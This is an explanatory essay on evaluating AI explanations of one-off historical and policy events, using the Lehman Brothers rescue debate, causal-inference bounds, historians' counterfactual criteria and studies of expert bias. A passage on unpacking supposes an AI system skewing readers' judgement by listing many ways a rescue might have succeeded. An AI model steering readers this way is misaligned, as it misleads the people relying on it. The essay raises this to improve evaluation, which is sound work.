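# Judging AI explanations of historical, economic and policy outcomes that happened only once

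## Why the causes of a one-off event cannot be checked directly

Historians, economists and policy analysts often study the causes of one-off events, which nobody can repeat with one factor changed. They ask why a war broke out, whether a reform raised employment, or what would have followed from another decision. People now put such questions to AI systems, chiefly large language models. The answer usually contains a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if something in the past had been different. Because that different past never happened, nobody can check the claim directly. Researchers instead ask experts to grade AI explanations, compare the explanations with published estimates, test AI systems in simulated worlds, score their forecasts, look for contradictions between their answers, or have two systems debate. The main worry with all these methods is that a wrong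 explanation can still convince its judges.

The 2008 financial crisis is a well-documented example. Would it have been as severe if the US authorities had rescued the investment bank Lehman Brothers?

### The dispute over Lehman Brothers

Lehman, which had assets of about $600 billion, filed for bankruptcy on September 15, 2008, after lenders had withdrawn their short-term funding and a sale to the British bank Barclays had failed. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had helped to save the investment bank Bear Stearns in March, and it lent to the insurer AIG the day after Lehman's filing. Ben Bernanke, the Fed's chairman at the time, later told Congress that the reason for the difference was legal. The Fed could lend only against adequate collateral, meaning assets it could keep if the borrower defaulted. Lehman needed fresh capital and an open-ended guarantee of its debts, and Bernanke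 (2010), in *Lessons from the failure of Lehman Brothers*, said that no agency had the authority to provide capital or an unsecured guarantee. Thomas Baxter, the top lawyer of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, gave the official inquiry the same reason and added that AIG had pledged its sound insurance businesses (Baxter, 2010).

The economist Laurence Ball rejects this explanation. The law required security that satisfied the lending Reserve Bank, and in *The Fed and Lehman Brothers*, Ball (2016) argues from the firm's accounts that Lehman had it. Ball estimates that Lehman needed about $88 billion to keep operating for some weeks or months and held at least $131 billion of assets that an existing Fed lending programme accepted as collateral. Ball found no evidence in the records from before the bankruptcy that officials had examined whether the collateral was adequate. Ball argues that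 they refused to lend because of political hostility to bailouts and because they failed to foresee the damage.

Documents can settle much of this dispute, including what the statute required, which assets Lehman owned, and what officials wrote to each other that weekend. They also show that Bernanke did not mention collateral when he first testified about the bankruptcy on September 23, and first raised it in a speech on October 7. Anyone with access to the archive can catch an AI system's errors about these facts. Whether Lehman was solvent is harder to establish, because that depends on what its property investments were worth when hardly anyone was buying. Ball puts the firm's net worth between minus $2 billion and plus $13 billion. *The Lender of Last Resort and the Lehman Bankruptcy*, a sceptical reply from Money and Banking, cites an estimate of minus $100 billion to minus $200 billion.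 Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that he still could not say whether Lehman had been solvent.

Nobody can observe the economy that would have followed a rescue of Lehman, so writers can only estimate what its failure caused, and their estimates differ. According to Money and Banking, saving Lehman would probably have only postponed the worst. By one academic measure, the US financial system was already more than $900 billion short of capital at the end of July 2008, and Lehman was not among the ten firms that contributed most to the gap. The economist Kenneth Rogoff, as reported in The Economist's *What if?* (2009), thought that some other firm would have failed with similar results. In The Salt Lake Tribune's *Would saving Lehman have saved us from the Great Recession?* (2018), the journalist Matt O'Brien guesses that without the panic,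 unemployment might have peaked at 7 or 8% instead of 10%. Politics complicates all of these accounts, because Congress approved its $700 billion rescue fund only amid the chaos after Lehman's failure. A government that saved Lehman might therefore have lost the chance to support everyone else.

Ball thinks any likely result of a rescue would have been less disruptive than the bankruptcy, but accepts that no one will ever know what would have happened to Lehman in the long term. So even if Ball is completely right about the law, the question of severity remains open.

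### Potential outcomes

Statisticians define the effect of a cause by comparing two potential outcomes for the same unit, such as a patient, a bank or a national economy at a given date. Y₁ is the unit's outcome with the cause, Y₀ is its outcome without it, and the effect is the difference, Y₁ − Y₀. A cause, in this sense, is something that could have been different for the unit and that makes a difference to its outcome. If the unit is the US economy in September 2008 and the cause is Lehman's bankruptcy, Y₁ is the unemployment peak of 10%. If O'Brien's guess were right, Y₀ would be 7 or 8% and the effect 2 or 3 percentage points. But that guess can't be checked against a measured Y₀, because nobody could observe the same economy without the bankruptcy.

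Nobody can observe the same unit both with and without a cause at the same time, so nobody can directly observe the cause's effect on that unit. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the "fundamental problem of causal inference" and described two ways around it. One is to assume that things stay the same between trials. For example, a person who flicks a light switch off and then on believes that the room would have stayed dark without the second flick, because it has done so before. The other is to estimate the average effect across many units instead of the effect on one. If researchers randomly choose which units to expose to the cause, the difference between the average outcomes of the exposed and unexposed groups estimates the average effect.

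Comparing an event with a similar case and averaging over many cases both depend on assumptions that no one can test directly, and both methods fit the 2008 crisis badly. One could compare Lehman with Bear Stearns, whose rescue six months earlier calmed the markets for a time. But the comparison works only if the financial system would have responded to a rescue in September as it did in March, and banks had taken further heavy losses in between. Averaging requires many cases, and there was only one American economy in September 2008.

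A causal claim also requires us to specify the alternative. "Rescuing Lehman" could mean a few weeks of overnight loans, a government guarantee until Barclays completed its purchase, or public capital for every large bank, and each leads to a different Y₀. *The Probability of Causation* (Dawid, Musio and Murtas, 2017) gives the example of a woman who took two aspirins but might otherwise have taken none, taken three, or gone to bed with a wet towel round her head. The philosopher Veli Virmajoki proposes that historians stipulate the change, altering one factor and leaving the other relevant factors alone. This fixes the starting point, but Virmajoki (2024), in *On the Function and Nature of Historical Counterfactuals*, considers it a more serious difficulty to trace what happens next, because there is by definition no direct evidence about it.

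### Average effects, single causes and other choices

Much confusion about causal claims comes from treating different questions as one, such as whether a drug can cause a disease and whether it caused a particular patient's disease. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) describes a lawsuit in which both questions mattered. More than three thousand women sued Pfizer, saying that its cholesterol drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. They had to show that Lipitor can cause diabetes and that it had caused theirs. The court was willing to consider the first claim for the highest dose, but it ruled that the women in the two test cases could not establish the second.

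The general question about bank rescues is whether rescuing large failing banks makes recessions milder on average. A narrower question is whether Lehman's bankruptcy was a cause of the severity of the 2008 crisis. Working out what would have followed from another choice requires more than answering either question, because it means describing a whole course of events, including what would have become of AIG, what Congress would have done and whether Europe's debt crisis would have taken the same path. A good estimate of the average effect is evidence about Lehman's role and about what would have followed from another choice, but it settles neither. Similarly, a drug can raise the rate of diabetes across a population without having played any part in one patient's illness.

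When a court asks whether a drug caused a patient's diabetes, it already knows that the patient took the drug and fell ill. As Dawid and Musio observe, only the relation between these two facts is uncertain, and no later event will reveal it. By contrast, a doctor who forecasts whether a patient will develop diabetes can check the forecast by waiting to see what happens.

An outcome can have more than one cause. The severe recession in 2008 may have required both the collapse in house prices and the bankruptcy of Lehman Brothers, in which case each was a cause. Because both claims can be true, the probabilities an analyst assigns to them can add up to more than 100%. An AI system that blames the housing market does not necessarily contradict one that blames the failure to save Lehman.

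### Seeing a policy and imposing one

Records of past crises contain many rescues, but the outcomes that followed them don't directly show the effect of a rescue. Causal inference has separate notation for the two. P(Y | X) is the probability of Y in cases where X happens to occur, and a forecast of it is called a conditional forecast. P(Y | do(X)) is the probability of Y if someone brings X about from outside, whatever would otherwise have led to X, and a forecast of it is called an interventional forecast. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023) illustrates the difference with sailors. P(healthy | fruit) is the probability of health among the sailors who ate fruit, while P(healthy | do(fruit)) is the probability of health across the whole crew if everyone were ordered to eat it. If the fruit-eaters were mostly officers with better quarters, the two probabilities would differ.

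They can even point in opposite directions. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all banking troubles are grave and half are mild. Governments step in with a rescue in 90% of the grave cases and 10% of the mild ones. After grave trouble a severe recession follows 60% of the time with a rescue and 80% without; after mild trouble, 10% with and 20% without. Rescues thus reduce the risk in both kinds of trouble. Yet the record looks like this:

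- P(severe recession | rescue) = 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 10% = 55%
- P(severe recession | no rescue) = 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 20% = 26%

Someone who took these conditional figures for effects would conclude that rescues double the danger. If instead an outside authority imposed the policy regardless of how grave the trouble was, half the cases under each policy would be grave, and the figures would be:

- P(severe recession | do(rescue)) = 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10% = 35%
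- P(severe recession | do(no rescue)) = 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20% = 50%

The distortion, which statisticians call confounding, arises because governments rescue banks when conditions are already bad. Central banks similarly change interest rates in response to the economy they are trying to steer.

Knowing the correct value of P(Y | do(X)) is not enough to answer the counterfactual question. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) distinguishes "What if I take aspirin, will my headache be cured?" from "Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?" The second question asks for the probability that the headache would have persisted without aspirin, given that the person took it and recovered. Knowing aspirin's average effect narrows that probability to a range, which can be calculated exactly, but does not determine a single value.

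### How much a perfect trial reveals about one case

Imagine a randomised trial so large that chance plays no part in its result. With the cause, 30% of people show the outcome; without it, 12% do. Dawid and colleagues use these numbers for aspirin and recovery from a headache. Ann, who resembles the people in the trial, took aspirin and recovered. How probable is it that she needed the aspirin? In symbols, this probability of causation is

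PC = P(Y₀ = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1),

where 1 stands for "yes" and 0 for "no": the probability that Ann would not have recovered without aspirin, given that she took it and recovered.

The 30% who recover with aspirin consist of people who needed it and people who would have recovered anyway. Those who would have recovered anyway cannot be more than 12% of the population, because only 12% recover without aspirin. They could be as few as none, if aspirin would have stopped every one of those 12% from recovering. People who needed the aspirin therefore make up between 18% and 30% of the population. Dividing by the 30% who recover with it gives

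(0.30 − 0.12)/0.30 = 60% ≤ PC ≤ 0.30/0.30 = 100%.

The two extremes correspond to the following populations of 100 people.

| | Aspirin never prevents recovery | Aspirin prevents recovery in 12 people |
|---|---|---|
| Recover either way | 12 | 0 |
| Recover only with aspirin | 18 | 30 |
| Recover only without aspirin | 0 | 12 |
| Recover in neither case | 70 | 58 |
| Trial result with aspirin | 30% | 30% |
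| Trial result without aspirin | 12% | 12% |
| Probability that Ann needed it | 60% | 100% |

A trial of any size gives the same results in both populations. More data of the same kind could only make the 30% and the 12% more precise, and in this example they are already exact, so the range would stay at 60 to 100%. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, first published in 2000, proved that bounds of this type are the narrowest possible without stronger assumptions.

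Courts face this problem when they decide liability, and many use a doubled risk as the threshold. If a cause more than doubles the frequency of an outcome, and there is no confounding, the probability of causation (PC) must exceed 50%. But PC may also exceed 50% when the increase is smaller, so a defendant cannot prove innocence by showing that the risk less than doubled.

Other information can narrow the range for the probability of causation (PC). If aspirin never prevents recovery, PC is exactly 60%, but no experiment can confirm that assumption, because we can't observe the same person both with and without aspirin. Knowing the mechanism is more useful. Dawid and colleagues construct an example with the same recovery rates, 30% with aspirin and 12% without, in which aspirin works entirely through one measurable intermediate step. Data on that step lower the upper limit from 100% to 76%.

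Data on people who choose for themselves whether to take aspirin can also help. Suppose that in a population which decides as Ann does, 12% of everyone both skip the aspirin and recover. These people account for all the recoveries that would happen if nobody took aspirin. Therefore, nobody who took it and recovered would have recovered without it, so PC is 100%.

Researchers cannot run a randomized trial on a one-off event, because they cannot repeat September 2008 many times and assign rescues at random. Past rescues happened because officials chose them. Tian and Pearl show that, without further assumptions, such observational records are compatible with any probability from 0 to 100% that the outcome would not have happened without the cause. A historian or an AI system that gives a narrower figure for Lehman relies on beliefs about how panics spread and how politicians behave. Those beliefs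 may be well founded, and historians and social scientists have rules for reasoning with them in single cases. But if one AI system estimates 65% and another estimates 95%, no later observation of 2008 will show which was closer.

### Testing a method where the answer is known

Nobody can check a verdict on Lehman against the truth, but researchers can test the method that produced it on other cases that have a ground truth, meaning a known correct answer. Some of these cases come from simulations that researchers can run twice with one factor changed, and others come from puzzles that state every rule of a small imaginary world.

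*Counterfactual Causal Inference in Natural Language with Large Language Models* (Gendron, Rožanec and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure in which a language model draws a diagram of the causes and effects in a text, changes one event and works out the consequences. Because real events offer no accessible ground truth, the researchers first tested the procedure on puzzles with three or four variables. In one puzzle, an employee has a high salary if they drink coffee or if a certain hidden factor is active, and nothing else matters. If the hidden factor is inactive, we can be certain that the employee would have had a high salary had they drunk coffee, because the rules are complete. The models tested, which newer ones have since overtaken, sometimes failed even when given the correct diagram, because they had trouble predicting what follows from the change. The researchers then applied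 the procedure to news articles, for which there is no answer key.

Their experiment tests the systems that give explanations. To test a method of judging explanations, such as a panel of experts or a second AI system that grades them, an evaluator has to add a false rival account. True accounts are often better argued than false ones, and in those pairs a judge who only rewards clear and confident prose will look like a good judge of causes. Pairs are informative when the false account is better argued, with more detail, a smoother story and quicker replies to objections.

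Suppose a panel picks the true account in 90 of 100 pairs when both sides argue equally well, but in only 35 of 100 when the false side argues better, fewer than the 50 expected from tossing a coin. The panel's 90% accuracy on evenly argued pairs would not protect against a persuasive explanation whose causal claim is false.

Studies of AI causal reasoning give reason for caution about whether the result carries over to cases with no known answer. Zhao, Yan and Hu (2026), in *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models*, report that advanced models do very well on a counterfactual test in which each item changes a single premise, but warn that this performance may not extend to long accounts with many interacting events and unobserved factors. On a related task, models that were accurate at picking a cause from a few sentences did much worse when they had to rate the strength of several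 causes in long texts. Judges may lose accuracy in the same way. A judge can work through a four-variable puzzle and discover that the eloquent answer is wrong, but cannot do the same for the Lehman case, so style may count for more there.

Failure on known cases is easier to interpret than success. If a method rates a better-argued falsehood above the truth when the truth is known, evaluators have no reason to trust it when the truth is unknown. Passing the test justifies some trust in the method on similar cases, and evaluators can find out how far this extends by making the known cases gradually harder, with more variables, hidden causes and longer chains of events. If accuracy already falls as the number of variables rises from four to forty, there is little reason to rely on the method to judge explanations of a financial crisis.

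## How historians and social scientists judge a single case, and how well experts do it

Historians and social scientists have long judged the causes of one-off events without a known correct answer to check against. They have rules for telling a careful counterfactual from a careless one, and methods for weighing the evidence from a single case. An evaluator can apply both to an AI system's explanation. Psychologists have also found in tests that experts' judgements of what might have happened shift with things that should not matter, such as how much detail a question contains.

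### Six criteria for a good counterfactual

The sociologist Max Weber described the basic procedure in 1905, as the philosopher Julian Reiss recounts in *Counterfactuals, Thought Experiments and Singular Causal Analysis in History*. The historian imagines that one part of an event had been different, then uses general rules of experience to judge whether the same result would have followed. A historian who is free to pick any change and any rule can reach almost any conclusion. In *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996), the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the political scientist Aaron Belkin therefore proposed six criteria for judging such arguments, which later writers have mostly kept.

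First, a counterfactual should be clear about both the change and the result. Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, discusses the claim that the First World War would not have happened without the assassination of the Austrian archduke Franz Ferdinand. "Without the assassination" could mean that the assassin missed, killed only the archduke's wife, or never fired, and Austria-Hungary might have reacted differently in each case. "No war" could mean no world war that summer, no war between Austria and Serbia, or no war for several years. But Levy warns against too much precision, since every added detail makes the imagined course of events less likely.

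The assumptions behind a counterfactual must also be consistent with each other and with the imagined change. The economic historian Robert Fogel argued that the nineteenth-century American economy would have grown only slightly more slowly without railways, partly because inventors would have had a reason to develop the internal combustion engine sooner. The philosopher Jon Elster replied that a country able to build cars would have been able to build railways. Lebow (2000), in *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?*, gives an example where the inconsistency is harder to spot. If Richard Nixon had beaten John F. Kennedy in the 1960 election, it seems reasonable that he would have bombed the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, because he was more hawkish than Kennedy. But a hawkish Nixon might well have sent American forces to save the failing Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961. If they had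 overthrown Fidel Castro, there would have been no communist Cuba to put missiles in.

Tetlock and Belkin also advise rewriting as little history as possible. A few disputed ballots in Florida decided the US election of 2000, so we can easily imagine Al Gore as president in 2003 instead of George W. Bush. Whether Gore would have invaded Iraq is a separate question. The political scientist Frank Harvey studied Gore's beliefs, likely advisers and political constraints, and concluded that he probably would have, contrary to what many people assume. By contrast, a democratic Soviet Union in 1945 would have required so many earlier changes that, in Levy's view, nobody could trace its effect on the Cold War.

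Historians who follow this rule also ask how the change could have come about. The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong wanted to know what would have happened if Britain had confronted Hitler over Czechoslovakia in 1938. The prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, was too committed to appeasement for a change of heart to be believable. Khong asked instead whether a known opponent of appeasement, such as Winston Churchill, could have been prime minister by then, and found that one could. In *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals* (2020), Virmajoki argues that the rule is not universal, because even a far-fetched change can explain an outcome if the outcome depended on it. The trouble with giving Napoleon missiles is that historians have no similar case to compare it with.

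A counterfactual should fit well-established theory. The claim that a firmer Britain would have restrained Hitler relies on the theory of deterrence, which holds that aggressors back down when their opponents show strength and resolve. Khong found some direct support for it. When the French prime minister threatened to walk out of the Munich talks, Hitler denied that he planned to annex any Czechs. But the theory itself is less secure. Lebow and the political scientist Janice Gross Stein found that researchers had tested it on data sets with an ideological slant, which affected both the confrontations they included and the ones they counted as Western successes. Lebow thinks that international relations has no generally accepted theories. If so, each school of thought can find a theory to support the counterfactuals that suit it.

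The fifth criterion is agreement with statistical patterns. Someone who claims that history would have gone differently under another leader can cite the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, who compared successful assassinations of leaders with failed attempts. They argued that chance decides which attempts succeed, so the comparison resembles an experiment. Only the successful assassinations changed the likelihood of war. Other patterns are weaker, such as the claim that democracies do not fight each other. Tetlock and Belkin acknowledge that critics have challenged the samples and definitions behind that claim and suggested that confounding explains the pattern.

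Finally, the reasoning behind a counterfactual should have implications that researchers can test. After the Cuban missile crisis, former Kennedy officials and many scholars maintained that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would not have sent the missiles if Kennedy had acted more decisively in earlier confrontations. Researchers could test this explanation because it implied that Khrushchev had doubted Kennedy's resolve. Soviet evidence that came to light in the Gorbachev era suggested the opposite, according to Lebow. Khrushchev had overestimated Kennedy's resolve, and he sent the missiles secretly because he expected the US Navy to stop any ships known to be carrying them. By then the officials' mistaken explanation had been the conventional wisdom for decades and had influenced American policy in Vietnam.

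Lebow adds two warnings about what happens after the change. First, probabilities multiply along a chain of events, so a story that needs five steps, each with a 50% chance given the previous ones, has about a 3% chance overall. Yet a story with five plausible steps can sound more convincing than a claim about the result alone. Second, history may return to its old course. Many people have said that the Viet Cong attack on the American base at Pleiku in 1965 caused the United States to escalate the Vietnam War. The US national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, remarked that "Pleikus are like streetcars", meaning that anyone who misses one can catch the next. Rogoff's view that some other firm would have failed in Lehman's place follows the same reasoning.

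A counterfactual can meet all these criteria and still be false. Lebow expects them only to weed out poor arguments. He concludes that the First World War would almost certainly not have occurred without the assassination, while the historian Paul Schroeder concludes that too much would have had to change for Europe to avoid it. An AI system's account of a Lehman rescue could be clear and consistent, and change little of what happened, yet be wrong about how lenders would have reacted.

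### Should historians use counterfactuals at all?

Many historians distrust counterfactual history. Richard Evans, the best-known recent critic, argues in *Altered Pasts* (2013) that history involves too many variables for anyone to construct a serious alternative, and that imagination replaces evidence as the story moves away from its starting point. His chief target is the historian Niall Ferguson, whose alternative histories he considers wishful thinking. History News Network's *So Ductile Is History in the Hands of Man!* recounts Ferguson's argument that if Britain had let Germany win the First World War, it could have prevented the rise of fascism and communism, and the British Empire would have survived the century.

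The usual reply is that historians cannot avoid counterfactuals, because nearly every causal claim implies one. The claim that Lehman's failure made the recession worse, for example, implies that the recession would have been milder without it. Virmajoki argues that anyone who accepts that historians can explain events causally, as Evans does, already believes that historical counterfactuals are possible. The historian E. H. Carr dismissed counterfactuals as parlour games, but he also wrote that Stalin had hijacked the Bolshevik Revolution, which implies that socialism would have developed differently without Stalin. Levy allows one exception. Claiming only that a cause was sufficient for an outcome implies nothing about what would have happened without that cause, because something else might have produced the same outcome.

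This reply works for short counterfactuals but not for Ferguson's. Evans can accept that Britain's entry into the war in 1914 affected the fighting that autumn and still deny that anyone knows what it did to the empire fifty years later. Levy likewise says confidence should fall as the chain of events grows longer. An AI system may have good grounds for saying how a rescue of Lehman would have affected lending the following week, but it has much weaker grounds for a confident account of the European debt crisis that would have followed.

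### Tracing the steps and weighing the evidence

In process tracing, researchers look within a single case for the steps by which a cause would have produced its outcome. The day after Lehman filed for bankruptcy, the Reserve Primary Fund, a money market fund holding $785 million of Lehman's debt, announced that its shares were worth less than the dollar investors expected. Investors then pulled money out of similar funds, which had been lending to companies. Each step left dated records, so a researcher can check whether the losses came from Lehman and whether the withdrawals came afterwards. If the withdrawals had started a week before the bankruptcy, this explanation would fail. Levy recommends combining process tracing with counterfactuals, but notes that nobody can trace steps through events that never happened.

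The political scientist Tasha Fairfield and the physicist Andrew Charman have put process tracing into the terms of probability theory, most fully in *Social Inquiry and Bayesian Inference* (2022). The researcher supposes that one explanation is true and asks how probable the evidence would be, then does the same for a rival explanation. What counts is the ratio of the two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio:

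odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | A) / P(evidence | B).

Take two accounts of why the Fed refused to lend to Lehman. In account A, officials mainly feared the political reaction to another bailout. In account B, they believed that the law forbade the loan. Suppose that exactly one account is true and that a researcher starts by giving each 50%. An archivist then finds a memo, written on the weekend of the bankruptcy, that discusses public anger at length and never mentions collateral. The memo and all the figures here are invented. If the chance of finding such a memo is 0.6 under account A and 0.2 under account B, then

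P(A | memo) = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.30 / 0.40 = 75%.

Now suppose an AI system's explanation adds a vivid scene in which exhausted officials argue until three in the morning over cold pizza. The scene makes the explanation more convincing but no more probable, even if it is real, because officials would have been just as tired and hungry under either account. If the scene has a probability of 0.3 under both, the likelihood ratio is 1. The researcher who started at 50% would stay there after learning of the scene alone, and the one who has read the memo would stay at 75%.

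The result is only as reliable as the estimates used to calculate it. A researcher who thinks the memo has a probability of 0.4 under account A and 0.3 under account B ends at 57% instead of 75%. One who accepts the original figures but starts with a 20% probability for account A ends at 43%. Counting the same evidence more than once also distorts the result. If three newspapers quote the memo and a reader treats the articles as three independent discoveries, the likelihood ratio becomes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 and the probability rises from 75% to 96%. An AI system that cites many sources with a common origin could mislead its readers in this way.

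A system can also mislead by leaving out documents that favour the other account. No calculation on the remaining evidence can detect this omission, or show that both accounts are wrong, for instance because officials failed to foresee the damage. The 75% concerns only why the Fed refused, not how severe the recession would have been if it had agreed.

### Building a comparison for one country or state

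When there are good data on similar places, researchers can estimate the missing outcome statistically. The synthetic control method does this for a single country or state by combining others into an artificial twin. Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller (2010), in *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies*, applied it to a tobacco programme that California's voters approved in 1988, which raised the tax on cigarettes and paid for campaigns against smoking. No single state resembled California closely enough. The researchers therefore chose weights for several states, mainly Utah, Nevada, Montana and Colorado, so that the weighted average matched California's cigarette sales in the years before the programme. The estimated effect in a later year is

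effect = Y(California) − [w₁Y(state 1) + w₂Y(state 2) + …],

where Y is cigarette sales per person and the weights w are positive or zero and add up to 1. By 2000, Californians were buying about 26 fewer packs per person a year than their artificial twin.

To see whether such a gap could arise by chance, the researchers repeated the procedure for each of the 38 other states in the data, as if that state had adopted the programme. None diverged from its twin as sharply as California did, relative to how closely the two had matched before the programme. If the programme had done nothing and every state had been equally likely to show the largest divergence, California would have had a 1 in 39 chance (about 2.6%) of showing it.

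The method assumes that the twin would have kept matching California if there had been no programme, and that the programme did not affect the other states. The second assumption rules out applying the method straightforwardly to Lehman, because the panic spread to almost every country that could have served as a comparison. Where the method works, it gives evaluators an estimate that does not depend on how persuasive an explanation sounds.

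### Knowing how it ended

In most cases there is no such estimate, and evaluators turn to experts. Experts judging a past event know how it turned out, and this affects their judgement more than they realise. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this effect, now called hindsight bias, in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). In one experiment, participants read a short account of the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group of 20 did not learn how the war ended. Four other groups of 20 were each given a different ending and told it was the true one. Everyone then estimated how likely each of the four endings had been, given the account.

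| Ending | Judged likelihood without knowing the ending | Judged likelihood when told that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Each of the four endings looked much more likely to the people who believed it had happened, although at most one could be true. They also changed their minds about which facts in the account were relevant. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked participants to answer as they would have without knowing the ending, and they still overestimated how likely they would have found it. These were students reading about an unfamiliar war, so the effect may differ in size for historians. But a historian who grades an explanation of the 2008 crisis can't forget that the crisis happened, and may be too easily convinced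 by an explanation that makes it look inevitable.

### Near-misses and favourite theories

Experts also tend to judge counterfactuals by whether they suit their theories. In *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief-System Defenses* (1998), Tetlock asked professional observers of world politics to assess claims that history had nearly taken a different turn. They tended to reject such claims when these threatened their preferred explanation of the past, but to accept them when they excused a failed forecast of their own. For example, an expert who had predicted that the Soviet Union would survive could say that the hardliners' coup of 1991 had almost succeeded. Both tendencies were strongest among experts who preferred simple explanations and disliked leaving questions open.

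In related work from 1999, Tetlock asked specialists to imagine that researchers had found new documents in the Kremlin archives. The specialists were more critical of the researchers' methods when the documents contradicted their own view of Soviet history. A panel of graders could similarly demand better evidence for AI explanations that they dislike.

Tetlock's largest early study covered 284 experts and about 29,000 predictions. According to *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014), the experts showed overconfidence, hindsight bias and self-serving counterfactual reasoning, and struggled to outperform even simple statistical models. Tetlock and colleagues also point out that the study was not designed to bring out the experts' best work. It had no public winners or losers, and Tetlock had to promise the participants anonymity. In later tournaments sponsored by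 the US intelligence research agency IARPA, training and teamwork made forecasters more accurate. But those forecasters eventually learned whether they had been right, which experts on the causes of past events never do.

### When imagining alternatives makes them seem likelier

Experts can give inconsistent answers when asked to imagine how else events could have gone, which is one possible way to correct hindsight bias. In one experiment, which Lebow describes, he and Tetlock asked foreign policy experts about the Cuban missile crisis, which ended peacefully. They asked when some peaceful ending had become inevitable, and when every more violent ending had become impossible. Both questions ask for the same date, but the experts' answers differed systematically, even though the questions were almost side by side. The experts saw more room for a different outcome when they considered the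 violent endings.

In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (Tetlock and Lebow, 2001), some experts judged the probability of all the violent endings together. Others judged them separately, according to whether the fighting spread beyond the Caribbean, how many people it killed and whether anyone used nuclear weapons. Splitting up the possibilities this way, which is called unpacking, raised the judged probability of violence so much that the probabilities of all the possible endings added up to more than 100%.

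With invented figures, an expert might give peace 80% and all violent endings together 20%. Asked about the violent endings one by one, the same expert might give 15% to fighting confined to Cuba, 15% to a wider conventional war and 10% to a nuclear exchange. These add up to 40%, and with the 80% for peace the total is 120%. The expert has learned nothing new about 1962. (Researchers look for the same incoherence in the answers of AI systems.)

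Experts who were comfortable with open questions were less inclined to dismiss near-misses for the sake of a theory, but the same habit led them to inflate the probabilities most. An AI system could exploit this weakness without stating anything false. If it describes six ways a rescue of Lehman might have calmed the markets and mentions only briefly that the rescue might have failed, a reader will probably overestimate the chance of success.

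### Many teams, one data set

Experts can disagree widely even when they analyse the same data. *Observing Many Researchers Using the Same Data and Hypothesis Reveals a Hidden Universe of Uncertainty* (Breznau et al., 2022) describes an experiment in which 73 research teams used the same international survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams ran more than 1,200 statistical models. About 25% of the estimates showed immigration significantly reducing support, about 17% showed it significantly increasing support, and the rest showed no clear effect. Some teams drew more than one conclusion. Of the 89 conclusions in total, 54 rejected the hypothesis, 23 supported it, and 12 were that the data could not test it.

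The organisers recorded every decision they could identify in the teams' work, such as which countries to include and how to measure immigration. These decisions explained less than 5% of the variation in the estimates. The researchers' expertise and prior beliefs also explained little, which seems to conflict with Tetlock's findings about favourite theories. But a later analysis of the same experiment, *Ideological Bias in Estimates of the Impact of Immigration* (Borjas and Breznau, 2024), found that teams that favoured immigration tended to report more positive effects than teams that opposed it. Ideology may therefore have influenced the results, but most of the disagreement remains unexplained.

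### What this means for grading AI

Agreement with an expert is poor evidence that an AI system's causal claim is true. Two of the 89 conclusions picked at random have only about a 45% chance of agreeing. A system that contradicts one qualified team may well agree with the next, so an evaluator learns little by consulting a single expert. A larger panel shows how much experts disagree, but if its members share a theory, or are all influenced by knowing the outcome, they can all agree on a wrong explanation.

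Evaluators can reduce some of these problems by recruiting graders from rival schools of thought and asking for their views on the case before showing them any AI answers. Evaluators can then check whether graders simply reward answers they agree with. Telling graders to ignore the outcome is unlikely to help, given Fischhoff's second experiment. It would be better to have them read an equally detailed case for a rival explanation, and to require that their probabilities for all the possible outcomes add up to 100%.

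Experts are also more reliable on some questions than on others. A specialist on the Federal Reserve can check whether a memo exists, whether the AI system quoted it fairly and whether it left out documents that support a different conclusion. They can also estimate how likely the memo would have been if each competing explanation were true, and other specialists can challenge that estimate. A single score for how convincing the whole explanation is would mix these judgements with the grader's hindsight, preferred theories and taste in prose.

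## Grading by expert panels, rubrics and model judges

Evaluators who have no answer key usually ask a panel of people, language models (model judges), or both to grade the answers. Most panels use a rubric, a written list of criteria, to give separate marks for qualities such as accurate dates or a clear account of how one event led to another. Graders can apply a rubric carefully and agree with each other but still give top marks to a false explanation.

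### How a panel works

The organisers first choose the graders. In *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026), which tested whether language models repeat distorted accounts of historical events, five graduate students in language technology compared the models' answers with a reference text. A careful reader can use such a text to spot an answer that denies a documented fact. Nobody can write a reference text for how the economy would have fared if Lehman had been rescued, so graders of that question need to know a lot about banking panics.

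The organisers then train the graders and hide who or what wrote each answer, which is called blinding. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes a typical procedure. The researchers recruited people with a master's degree or a PhD to grade essays on topics such as carbon capture, without telling them which experimental group each writer belonged to. Each grader passed a comprehension check, read two sample essays with suggested scores, and then graded five essays from 0 to 10 on five criteria and on overall quality. The researchers also told graders that they would have a better chance of a $10 bonus if their scores resembled those of other graders. This encourages consistency, but it also rewards a grader for ignoring an error that everyone else has missed. Blinding also doesn't reduce hindsight bias, because someone grading an explanation of the 2008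 crisis still knows the outcome, even without knowing who wrote the explanation.

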